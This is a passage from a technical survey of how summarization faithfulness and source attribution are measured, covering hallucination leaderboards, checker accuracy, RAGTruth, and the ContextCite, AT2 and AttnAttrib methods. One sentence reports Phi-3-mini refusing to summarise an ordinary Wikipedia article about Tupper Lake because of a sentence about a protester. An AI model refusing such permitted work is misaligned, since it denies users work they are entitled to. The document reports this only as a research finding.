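Researchers can also use human judgements like these to test the automatic checkers. Pagnoni and colleagues compared several checkers with their workers' verdicts, after correcting for differences between datasets and systems. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation with human judgement was 0.36 for FactCC, an entailment model, and 0.12 for ROUGE-1. FactCC's correlation on XSum was only 0.07. FactCC was trained on CNN/DailyMail text with artificial errors inserted. On CNN/DailyMail, it and the other entailment checker did significantly better on summaries from older systems than on those from BERTSum and BART. Pagnoni and colleagues infer that the artificial errors resembled the older systems' mistakes.

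*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) examined this point further with AggreFact, which pools earlier collections based on CNN/DailyMail and XSum and groups the summaries by the generation of model that wrote them. It found that much of the recent improvement in checkers was on summaries from the oldest models, which were no longer in use.

The pattern continued with language models. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same checkers on several collections. The table gives each checker's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries it accepts and the share of unfaithful ones it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. The AggreFact column covers only that collection's newest group of summaries, by BART and two similar models. The other two cover summaries by language models,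 from 2023 in RAGTruth and mostly from 2024 in FaithBench.

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (Vectara) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 52.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9 | 79.4 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 82.6 | 65.9 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 82.1 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

The two smallest checkers, with at most a few hundred million parameters, are much less accurate in the second column than in the first, even though Vectara had trained its checker partly on RAGTruth. The larger checkers lose little accuracy. All five do badly on FaithBench, but this is weaker evidence about newer summarisers because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose passages on which checkers disagreed. A checker's accuracy on AggreFact is therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge a current model's summaries.

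### RAGTruth and marked spans

In *RAGTruth* (2024), annotators marked the exact words in each response that the source does not support, which a verdict on a whole summary doesn't show. The responses are answers to questions, descriptions of businesses written from structured data, and summaries of news articles, some from CNN/DailyMail. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) According to *LUMINA* (2025), RAGTruth has 15,090 responses for training and 2,700 for testing, generated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

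Marking the unsupported words in a summary is useful for source attribution because a summary can be right about the event and wrong about one number. If the article supports everything in the sentence "Ostrey Bridge opened in 1934 and carried trams until 1962" except the last year, an annotator would mark only "1962". With a yes-or-no label, the annotator would have to reject the whole sentence, including the opening date, which a reader can confirm.

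Finding the marked words automatically is harder than judging a whole response. *RAGTruth* reports that a Llama model trained on its annotations could compete with GPT-4, which was given only instructions, but that none of the methods tested reliably located the exact words.

RAGTruth is still in use, largely because there is no replacement. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public collection of its kind, as far as its authors know, with human annotations detailed enough to test a checker token by token. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026) also tests on it. But the six models all date from 2023, so doing well on RAGTruth shows that a checker can find the mistakes of models that few people now use.

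### Vectara's leaderboard

Human marking is too slow to keep up with new models, so public rankings rely on automatic checkers. Vectara has run one of the best-known rankings since November 2023. Each model summarises the same set of short documents, and Vectara's own checker, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

Accounts differ on how many of those documents came from CNN/DailyMail. The 2023 launch post describes about a thousand documents "including" a set of CNN/DailyMail articles. The August 2025 version of the project page, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, describes them as "primarily" from CNN/DailyMail. The breakdown that Bao and colleagues published fits the launch post's description better.

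| Collection the documents came from | Share | Underlying text |
|---|---|---|
| XSum-Factuality | 27.3% | BBC news |
| FEVER | 25.9% | Wikipedia |
| Polytope | 18.8% | CNN/DailyMail |
| VitaminC | 11.2% | Wikipedia |
| SummEval | 9.9% | CNN/DailyMail |
| FRANK | 6.9% | CNN/DailyMail and BBC news |

Polytope and SummEval together make up 29% of the old leaderboard, and even if every FRANK document came from CNN/DailyMail, the dataset's share would be only 36%. The document lengths also suggest that most of the documents come from elsewhere. Tamber and colleagues give a median of about 217 words, and a quarter of the documents have 42 words or fewer, whereas the average CNN/DailyMail article has 781 tokens. The old leaderboard therefore mostly tests models on BBC news and Wikipedia, with roughly a third of its documents coming from CNN/DailyMail.

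At the launch, GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.0%, and the chat version of PaLM had the highest, at 27.2%. By August 2025, a model from Ant Group had the lowest rate, at 0.6%, and more than 20 models were at or below 2%. Some of this change was real improvement, but Vectara had also replaced its checker. Several of the original models stayed on the list, and their average summary length changed by less than a tenth of a word, so Vectara almost certainly rescored their old summaries.

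| Model | Rate, November 2023 | Rate, August 2025 | Average length, both dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 81.1 words |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.5% | 1.9% | 84.1 words |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% | 84.9 words |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% | 119.9 words |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% | 87.5 words |

Claude 2's rate doubled and GPT-4's fell by two-fifths, although neither model had written new summaries. Most of the difference must come from the checker. The set of documents behind the scores may also have changed slightly, since Vectara counts only those that every model summarised (831 out of 1,000 in 2025).

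Vectara later replaced the documents too, because the top models' scores had become too close to rank them meaningfully. The new set, which Vectara keeps private, has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Under the new, stricter instructions, models must not infer anything or use their own knowledge, and a summary may not exceed a fifth of the original's length.

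Rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, close to its 2.9% on the old set. GPT-5 had scored 1.4% on the old set at its high reasoning setting but now exceeded 10%, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had a rate of 13.6%. The old ranking was therefore a poor predictor of how models would handle longer and more technical documents. Vectara found that rates generally rose with article length and were consistently higher for complex articles.

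### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding also uses long documents, but its tasks go beyond summarization. Each of its 1,719 examples combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request, such as a question or a rewriting task, and an instruction to rely only on the document. Two language models judge each response, and a single unsupported claim fails it. The judges also fail evasive responses, even if they are faithful to the document. For example, a model would fail if it were asked why revenue fell and replied only that the company faced challenges.

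*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) gives results for the second version of the test. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points.

| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |

Newer models were not always better at keeping to the document. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it ranked first overall on the set of four tests that includes this one. It also did poorly on Vectara's new articles. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced most of the models in both rankings, so these results describe late 2025.

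As with Vectara's leaderboard, scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. LLM Stats' score-tracking page, *FACTS Grounding*, lists 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently from the first version of the test. The second version uses the same documents and requests but different judges with slightly different instructions, so the fall to 74.2% is probably due more to the judging than to the model.

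The new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and the counts here are calculated from the published rates. People rated 252 of the responses faithful and 68 unfaithful. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 unfaithful responses and wrongly failed 42 of the faithful ones. GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. The average of the two judges' scores for this sample would be about 70%, compared with 79% from the human ratings. If the judges make similar mistakes on the full test, the scores in the table are several points too low.

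### Few errors left to find

A hallucination rate of 0.6% on 831 documents means about five summaries with hallucinations, and 0.7% means about six. With so few errors, chance could move the leading model's rate between about 0.3% and 1.4%, a range that covers the top dozen or so models on the old leaderboard. Readers can use a test this easy to identify bad models, but not to find the best of several good ones.

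But the old leaderboard's checker overlooked some errors. FaithBench took its passages and summaries from that leaderboard, and at least one annotator found a clear, unwanted error in 30 of the 75 GPT-4o summaries (40%). Some of these 30 are debatable, because one annotator's objection was enough to count a summary. The leaderboard gave GPT-4o an error rate of 1.5%, or about 12 of 831 summaries. Even if all of GPT-4o's other summaries were perfect, its true rate on the thousand documents would be about 3%, twice the published figure. Bao and colleagues also tested the leaderboard's checker on these hard cases, and its balanced accuracy was 55%, barely better than guessing.

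The old set therefore still contains errors that a better checker could find. Tamber and colleagues built such a checker, FaithJudge, which has a language model judge a FaithBench summary after showing it the other nine summaries of the same passage with the annotators' marks. With o3-mini, FaithJudge reached 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, compared with 69% for the best method without such examples.

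### Copying

Copying whole sentences kept the pointer-generator's AIS score high, and it also helps the model in FRANK. On CNN/DailyMail, where the model copies a lot, 26% of its summaries had errors, about the same as for BART, a much stronger model. On XSum, where reference summaries rephrase far more, over 96% of the pointer-generator's summaries had errors. *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) also links copying to faithfulness, and estimates that about 70% of trained systems' summaries are faithful on CNN/DailyMail and about 20% on XSum.

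Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations by reproducing the whole article. They argue that the test is still worthwhile because models continue to make errors, which suggests that the models are not simply copying. Vectara limits summaries to one-fifth of the original length, so a model can't copy the whole article, but it can still copy a few sentences. The FACTS judges may detect a copied passage if it fails to answer the request.

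Neither rule measures how much of a faithful response the model put into its own words. A researcher could report that separately, for example as the share of summary sentences that appear whole in the article, as See and colleagues did for the pointer-generator. This would distinguish a model that copied nearly everything from one that had the same hallucination rate but copied less.

Short documents can instead lead models to add information. On the old leaderboard, a quarter of the passages had 42 words or fewer, while most models' summaries averaged between 60 and 100. A model that writes a summary of its usual length for a very short passage has to repeat itself or add information. Bao and colleagues found that some models made more unwanted errors on shorter passages, often by adding information from outside the passage.

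### Articles the model may already know

Researchers have shared the CNN/DailyMail articles as a dataset for about a decade. Most language models have probably seen at least some of them in training, along with other reports of the same events.

Memorizing a story could raise or lower a model's faithfulness score. The model may add a true detail that the article lacks, which a strict checker will count as an error. But memorization may also hide mistakes in reading the article. If the model misses the year in the article but has memorized it correctly, its summary will match the article and pass. None of the collections described here measures how often either happens. The effect on the score may be small, since the model is given the article, but the score can't show that the model relied on it.

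Vectara does not publish its new articles, and Google holds back some of the FACTS examples, which stops developers from training on them. This protection is only partial because the FACTS documents come from the web, so a model may already have been trained on those.

### Only one article to choose from

All of these summarisation tests give the model the article it must use. The model never has to find a source, choose between two that disagree, or work out which of several pages a statement came from. A perfect score would mean that the model adds nothing to the article it was given.

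Chatbots that search the web have to select their own sources, and they can do it badly. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) tested eight AI search tools. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the article among its first three results. The tools still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, while Grok 3 was wrong 94% of the time.

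These error rates aren't comparable with hallucination rates of a few per cent, because the tasks are very different. The tools the Tow Center tested had to search, and some may have failed because a publisher blocked them from its site. The study also didn't test whether the tools could summarise an article accurately once they had it. A model could do very well on one test and very badly on the other, so a low hallucination rate on news summaries is no reason to trust the links in a chatbot's answer.

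### The case for keeping CNN/DailyMail

Another advantage of supplying a single article is that the evidence is complete. An annotator who has read all of it can say with some confidence that a statement has no support, because nothing outside the article counts. When a system instead cites a Wikipedia page that no annotator has marked, it is unclear whether the page is a bad source or a good one that the annotators missed.

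The articles are also short enough to read in a few minutes. FRANK's crowd workers had no special expertise, yet their majority verdicts nearly always matched an expert's. Checking a response against a 32,000-token document takes far longer, and Bao and colleagues expect longer passages to make annotation harder and more expensive. Their experts already needed software that highlighted related sentences, because modern models rephrase so much that searching for matching words often finds nothing.

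A fixed set of articles also lets researchers reuse human annotations. FaithJudge relies on existing annotations of other summaries of the same article, so each annotated article becomes more useful as new models arrive. A private or constantly changing test set protects better against memorised answers but lacks this benefit.

For these reasons, CNN/DailyMail is now more useful for close study than for ranking models. With a few hundred articles and carefully marked summaries, researchers can see what kinds of unsupported statements a model makes and whether a checker catches them, even when the average error rate is too low to separate the best models.

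## ContextCite and AT2: removing sentences to see what an answer depends on

ContextCite, a 2024 method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, estimates which sentences in an article a model relied on to write a summary, which comparing the two texts can't show. It removes sentences from the article and measures how much less likely the model is to write the same summary. The researchers tried it on CNN/DailyMail articles and on Wikipedia pages from Natural Questions. Two methods from 2025 are meant to give similar results with less computation by using the model's internal attention weights.

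### Sources, removals and two measures

In these experiments, a source is a part of the text that the model receives. It could be a whole document or a single word, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, and a standard program splits the text into them. For a text with d sentences, an ablation vector v = (v₁, …, v_d) marks each sentence with 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it. On the three-sentence page about the invented Ostrey Bridge, the vector (1, 0, 1) removes the second sentence.

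Let C be the full text, Q the question or request, and R the response that the model gave. If C(v) is the text that remains after the removals, then

f(v) = p(R | C(v), Q)

is the probability that the model would write exactly the same response from the shortened text. The model doesn't have to write anything new. It only has to calculate how likely the old response would have been, which takes a single run. When a response has several sentences, the researchers study them one at a time and treat the earlier ones as already written.

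An attribution method gives each sentence i a score τᵢ, meant to show how much the response depended on it. One way to judge the scores is the top-k drop, which is the fall in the log-probability of the response after removal of the k highest-scored sentences:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k sentences, Q).

If one method's top sentences cause a bigger drop than another's, it has found sentences that mattered more to the model.

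The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores, including the low ones. Researchers draw m random ablation vectors and, for each, add up the scores of the sentences that stay:

f̂(v) = τ₁v₁ + τ₂v₂ + … + τ_d v_d.

They then compare these predictions with the actual probabilities:

LDS = ρ({f(v⁽¹⁾), …, f(v⁽ᵐ⁾)}, {f̂(v⁽¹⁾), …, f̂(v⁽ᵐ⁾)}),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The LDS is 1 if the scores put the removals in exactly the right order of effect, and about 0 if they are no better than random.

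Both measures compare the model with itself, so researchers can calculate them without accepted answers such as the long answers in Natural Questions or the highlights in CNN/DailyMail.

### How ContextCite works

ContextCite finds its scores in five steps:

1. Make a set of shortened texts by removing sentences at random, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying.
2. Run the model on each shortened text to get f(v), the probability of the original response.
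3. Convert each probability p to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear equation that predicts the logit from which sentences stayed: logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d.
5. Use the weight wᵢ as the score of sentence i.

A linear equation can produce any number, but a probability must be between 0 and 1. The third step therefore uses the logit, which can also take any value.

For the fourth step, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use LASSO, a fitting method that pushes small weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This also lets ContextCite use fewer removals than there are sentences. In the paper's example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of removals needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

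Removing sentences 32 times requires 32 extra runs of the model, so tracing a response takes about 32 times as much compute as writing it. The runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every sentence of the response.

### A three-sentence example

The page about Ostrey Bridge has three sentences: (1) "Work on Ostrey Bridge began in 1931", (2) "The bridge opened to traffic in 1934" and (3) "Trams crossed it until 1952". A model that reads the page answers "1934" when someone asks when the bridge opened. Each sentence can be kept or removed, which gives eight combinations, few enough to try them all. Suppose the model gives the answer "1934" these invented probabilities.

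| Sentences kept | Probability of "1934" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3, or 1 and 2 | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3, or 2 alone | 0.881 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 3, or 1 alone | 0.029 | −3.5 |
| 3 alone, or none | 0.018 | −4.0 |

The equation that fits these numbers is

logit = −4 + 0.5v₁ + 6v₂ + 0v₃.

The sentence about the opening scores 6. The first sentence scores 0.5, perhaps because it tells the model which bridge the page is about, and the tram sentence scores 0. (LASSO would make the first two weights slightly smaller.)

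With these scores, the top-1 drop is log 0.924 − log 0.029, or about 3.5 in natural logarithms, so removing the second sentence makes the answer more than 30 times less likely. The LDS is 1 because the equation predicts every combination correctly.

Another method that matches words would give all the credit to the first sentence, the only one that contains "Ostrey". Removing that sentence lowers the probability only from 0.924 to 0.881, so the top-1 drop is about 0.05. The method's LDS is 0.45.

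### When the evidence appears twice

Suppose that the page repeats "The bridge opened to traffic in 1934" at the end, as a fourth sentence. The probability the model gives its answer rises slightly, to 0.953. Removing either copy lowers the probability only to 0.924, because the other copy still gives the date, but removing both lowers it to 0.029.

The model clearly takes the date from this page, since removing both copies of the date produces a top-2 drop of 3.5. A researcher who removed one sentence at a time would find that no sentence matters much, because the top-1 drop is only 0.03.

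ContextCite handles duplicated sentences better than removing one sentence at a time, because its random removals take out both copies about a quarter of the time. In this example, the best linear fit gives each copy a weight of 3.25, roughly half the weight the single sentence had. Both copies still rank at the top, but removing one lowers the logit by just 0.5, far less than its weight.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear equation to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest that users check the fit on a few removals they have set aside, for example by calculating the LDS. Here that check would wrongly suggest a good fit, because the equation still puts the removals in almost the right order. The LDS over all combinations of the four sentences is 0.98. Removing a particular sentence and looking at the probability directly would show whether that sentence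 was necessary.

More copies make the problem worse. With five, a random removal deletes all of them once in 32 attempts on average. A set of 32 removals has a 36% chance of never deleting all five, in which case it provides no evidence that the answer depends on the page.

Real articles contain repeats like these. One of the paper's examples is a Daily Mail story about the arrest of a betting firm's director. ContextCite scored the opening sentence, which reports the arrest, at 19.1 and a picture caption that says almost the same thing at 10.8. The dataset mixes captions into the story text, so its Daily Mail articles probably contain many more such pairs.

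A low score is therefore hard to interpret. When Llama-3-8B correctly answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin belonged to the Liberal Party, the highest-scored sentence in his Wikipedia article scored only 0.04. The article may have linked Askin to the party so often that no single mention mattered, or the model may have learned the answer in training and relied little on the article.

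### Sentences that depend on each other

Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of those around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text saying that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The model's response might then change because of this new meaning rather than because the information about Charlie is missing. News articles and Wikipedia pages are full of pronouns, so this could easily affect both datasets.

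A sentence in a response can depend on earlier sentences in the same response. Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1934. It was 18 years old when the trams stopped." The second sentence depends on the opening date, but the model can take that date from its own first sentence. Removing the date from the page would then have little effect on the second sentence, so ContextCite would miss the connection, even though the page is the original source of the date.

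### How many sentences matter

Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the relevant source sentences in 1,000 examples from each dataset. They asked Llama-3-8B to summarise each CNN/DailyMail article in up to three sentences, and to answer each question from Natural Questions using its Wikipedia page. For every sentence the model wrote, they removed the source sentences one at a time. They counted a source sentence as relevant if removing it at least doubled or halved the probability of the model's sentence.

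| | CNN/DailyMail | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sentences in the text | 32.4 | 103.3 |
| Largest number of sentences in a text | 172 | 353 |
| Relevant sentences per statement (95th percentile) | 11 | 6 |

95% of the statements in the news summaries had at most 11 relevant sentences, and 95% of those in the answers had at most six. The summaries probably depend on more sentences because each summary condenses several facts, while an answer often needs only one fact. The Wikipedia pages are about three times as long as the news articles, so most of their content makes no difference to the answer.

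These counts are probably too low, because removing one sentence at a time misses repeated evidence. If a page gives the answer in two places, both sentences may count as irrelevant.

### Results on CNN/DailyMail

CNN/DailyMail was one of three datasets in the main test of ContextCite. The others were HotpotQA and TyDi QA, which has questions about whole Wikipedia articles. The researchers took up to 1,000 validation examples from each and traced the responses of Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. They compared ContextCite with four other ways of scoring sentences:

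- removing each sentence on its own;
- averaging the model's attention to each sentence;
- measuring how sensitive the response is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each sentence (the gradient);
- comparing each sentence's meaning with that of the response.

With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all four on the top-1, top-3 and top-5 drops, and it improved further with more removals. It also had a high LDS on all three datasets. A smaller test of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on CNN/DailyMail and HotpotQA gave similar results.

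Removing one sentence at a time finds the sentence with the largest individual effect, so no method can beat it on the top-1 drop. But it takes one run per sentence. News articles in this test average about 32 sentences, so for CNN/DailyMail it takes about as many runs as ContextCite with 32 removals. ContextCite saves more runs on long Wikipedia pages, and it can detect repeated evidence in both kinds of text.

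Because of lead bias, tests on news articles need a baseline that simply picks the opening sentences, and none of the four alternatives does this. In the betting story, the three sentences ContextCite scores highest for the statement about the arrest are the first three in the article. A rule that always picked the first three would have found them without running the model. ContextCite's scores may still be correct, since the model may have relied on the opening.

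ContextCite can also find sentences that affect a model's response without supporting it. In a test on Wikipedia articles, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, in New York State. ContextCite traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire.

### Checking answers and pruning pages on Natural Questions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used Natural Questions for two practical tests of ContextCite, each with Llama-3-8B and 1,000 examples. In one, they tested whether the sentences that had led to an answer could help the model judge whether the answer was right. ContextCite picked the highest-scored sentences, using 256 runs of the model per answer. The researchers turned the question and answer into a full statement, showed the model only the selected sentences, and asked whether it could conclude that the statement was correct.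 They scored the answer by the probability the model gave to "yes".

They judged these scores by AUC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. The AUC was 4.8% higher with the top eight sentences than with the whole page. With the top 128 it was 0.4% lower, which is unsurprising because most pages have fewer than 128 sentences, so the model was again given nearly all the text.

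This test combines the two kinds of attribution. ContextCite finds the sentences that caused the answer, and the model then checks whether they support it. If the model had mistaken the year work began on Ostrey Bridge for the year it opened, it would process the sentence about 1931 again without the rest of the page, and this second pass might reveal the mistake.

In the other test, the model answered the question again using only the highest-scored sentences. Keeping 32 sentences produced the largest gain, raising the average F1 against the accepted answers by 1.3%, while keeping only four lowered it by 0.4%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that this pruning can help a model that found the right sentences but misread them among so much other text, but not one that relied on the wrong sentences, because those are the ones kept.

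Both tests used the accepted answers from Natural Questions to decide which of the model's answers were correct. They didn't compare ContextCite's choices with the long answers, so the results don't show how often it chose the passage that annotators had marked.

### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite has to repeat its computation for each new response. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tried to do most of the computation in advance. Their method, AT2, uses attention weights, which a language model already calculates as it generates text. Modern language models contain many attention heads, components whose attention weights determine how much each head draws on every earlier token when the model produces the next one.

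Averaging the attention weights over all heads takes little computation but is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, the average performed nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. One likely reason is that different heads focus on different words. In an example from the AT2 paper about field goals in an American football game, one head focused on the distances in the model's answer, while others focused on unrelated words.

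AT2 therefore learns how much to trust each head. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ θ_ℓh × A_ℓh(s),

where A_ℓh(s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the source while the model writes the response, and θ_ℓh is the learned weight for that head. The sum runs over all heads in all layers. The weights θ start out equal, which is the same as taking the average. Training then adjusts them until the scores predict the effects of random removals as well as possible.

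Training AT2 uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. Since ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per response, AT2 requires less computation overall after about 2,000 responses. AT2 suits a company that wants to trace every answer its chatbot gives, while ContextCite is better for a researcher with a few hundred examples.

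Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 validation examples from each of four datasets, including CNN/DailyMail and Natural Questions. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini and measured the top-5 drop and the LDS. Averaged over the four datasets, AT2 beat average attention and the gradient method, and did about as well as ContextCite with a substantial number of removals. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Because the tasks differ so much, the average could hide a weak result on one of them, but an appendix charts each dataset separately.

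AT2 did about equally well whether it was trained on examples from the dataset being tested or on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions and replies. It may therefore not need training on CNN/DailyMail to trace summaries of news articles. But it has to be trained separately for each language model, because it learns weights for that model's attention heads.

In one example of repeated evidence, a Daily Mail article about a man who confronted a car thief describes his injuries twice, in almost the same words. For Llama-3.1-8B's summary of the article, AT2 gave both descriptions high scores, as did ContextCite with 256 removals. But both methods add up separate scores for each source, so they can't represent that either description alone would have been enough.

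Attention is also an imperfect guide to causes because a model attends to whatever helps it assign probabilities to the possible next words, including those it doesn't choose. If it gave both 1931 and 1934 a substantial probability as the year Ostrey Bridge opened, it might attend to both dates, and AT2 could give a high score to the sentence about 1931 even though the model answered 1934.

### Tracing answers with a single head

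Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, went further and used just one attention head. They first looked for a circuit, a small set of components largely responsible for a model's performance on a task, in this case copying an answer from a supplied text.

The researchers took 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset. For each one, they had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 write a short text that replaced the true answer with a false but plausible one. One text placed Antarctica's highest mountain, Vinson Massif, in Africa, so a model that answered "Africa" must have taken it from the text. The researchers then replaced the activity of individual components with activity from a run on unrelated text, and measured how much less likely the answer became. About ten attention heads accounted for most of the effect.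 In each model, at least one of them focused sharply on the answer's words in the text.

AttnAttrib uses one such attention head. For each token of the answer, it finds the sentence containing the token that the head attends to most, then ranks these sentences and returns the top few. It needs no extra runs or training on removals, but someone first has to find the right head for each model.

In one of two tests on Natural Questions, Basu and colleagues checked whether it found the evidence annotators had marked for about 13,900 questions with short answers. It did better than asking the model to name its source, searching for similar sentences or using gradients. This mainly tests corroborative attribution, because the annotators marked the evidence without knowing what any model would use.

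For longer answers, they turned to removal. They took 1,000 examples from Natural Questions and 1,000 from CNN/DailyMail, and told the model to answer or summarise in sentences copied from the text. They then removed the passages that AttnAttrib had chosen and calculated

relative change = |(log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the passages, Q)) / log p(R | C without the passages, Q)|.

AttnAttrib consistently produced a larger relative change than the other methods tested, which did not include ContextCite. Unlike the top-k drop, this measure divides by the log-probability after the removal, so a small loss of confidence gives a high value when the model was almost certain of its response. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a relative change of 0.90, close to the maximum of 1 for any fall, while the top-k drop is about 0.1. Models are often very confident when they copy, so a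 high relative change is weaker evidence that the passage was essential.

One of the paper's examples from Natural Questions shows how removing a passage can change an answer. Asked about the origin of the phrase "Bob's your uncle", the model explained that the British prime minister Robert "Bob" Cecil had appointed his nephew Arthur Balfour as Chief Secretary for Ireland. With the chosen passage removed, it wrote that Cecil had "appointed someone as the conclusive one". The new answer no longer mentioned the nephew, so the passage clearly mattered. The odd wording probably arose because the removal had cut a sentence in the middle.

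The other question asked which two regions grow most of China's rice. Instead of answering, the model copied the top of the Wikipedia page, including HTML tags, a notice that the article needed updating and a caption about rice fields in Tongshan County. When the chosen passage was removed, the model wrote about rice crops along the Yangtze River and in the south, which is closer to an answer. Basu and colleagues count the disappearance of Tongshan County from the response as a sign that the method worked. That is fair as a test of causes, because the model did depend on the passage it copied, but a removal score can be high even when the response is useless.

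### What each test takes from the datasets

The same two dataset names cover several different tests.

| Test | Text the model receives | Accepted answers or highlights | Marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite: drops and LDS on CNN/DailyMail | Articles | Not used | None exists |
| ContextCite: checking and pruning on Natural Questions | Paragraphs and headings | Used to judge correctness | Not used as a key |
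| AT2: drops and LDS on both datasets | Articles; paragraphs and headings | Not used | Not used as a key |
| AttnAttrib: short answers on Natural Questions | Wikipedia text | Used to select questions | Used as the key |
| AttnAttrib: removal on both datasets | Articles; Wikipedia text | Not used as a key | Not used as a key |

The removal tests don't use the highlights, so they aren't affected by highlights that lack support in their articles, of which there are many, or by annotators having marked only one of several valid passages on a Wikipedia page. For both ContextCite and AT2, however, the researchers kept only questions that the page could answer, presumably by relying on the annotators' labels.

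The evaluations of ContextCite and AT2 also left out long pages. For ContextCite, the text had to fit within Llama-3-8B's limit of 8,192 tokens, with 512 reserved for the response. For AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues set a limit of 20,000 characters, roughly 3,300 English words. The average page in Natural Questions is longer than that before any text is removed, so AT2's results describe the dataset's shorter pages.

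### Answers in tables and lists

The experiments in both the ContextCite and AT2 papers used only the paragraphs and headings of each Wikipedia page. Neither paper discusses how this affects questions whose evidence is elsewhere on the page, but the effect can be estimated from the annotations. Since 19% of the long answers in the training data are tables and about 8% are lists, list items or table rows, the passage that the annotator marked would be missing for roughly a quarter of the questions, or around 100 in a sample of 400.

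The true share could be higher for AT2, because a page that is mostly tables becomes much shorter without them and is then more likely to fall under the 20,000-character limit. The share could also be lower if the researchers checked that each question still had an answer in the remaining text.

A question can still be answered without the marked passage if another paragraph contains the same information. If none does, the model has to answer from memory, guess, or reply that the text doesn't contain the answer. Removing individual sentences would probably have little effect on any of these responses, so the top-k drop would be small however good the attribution method was.

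All the methods in a comparison are tested on the same pages, so the missing tables are more likely to narrow the gaps between methods than to change their order. The missing tables matter more in comparisons across datasets. A smaller average drop on Natural Questions than on CNN/DailyMail could mean that models rely less on Wikipedia pages than on news articles, or that the researchers removed the evidence along with the tables.

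The tests of answer checking and pruning have a related problem. The model was instructed to say if the text didn't contain the answer, but it would have been marked wrong for correctly saying this about a stripped page, because the accepted answer came from the full page. This may partly explain why Llama-3-8B's average F1 in the pruning test stayed below 0.55 no matter how many sentences it received.

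## Testing whether an answer came from the page or from memory

Removing a sentence from a page is a poor test when the model has already learned the information in training, as is often the case with Wikipedia articles and old news stories. The model can then answer from memory and cite a page that supports the answer but that it never used. An AIS rater would accept that citation.

### Answering Natural Questions without a page

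A model can learn some of the test answers from the training set. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) compared the 3,610 test questions in the open version of Natural Questions with its training questions and found that 63.6% of the test questions share an answer with some training question. Of 1,000 test questions checked by hand, 32.5% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. Most paraphrases differed by only a word or two. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appears in the training set as "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

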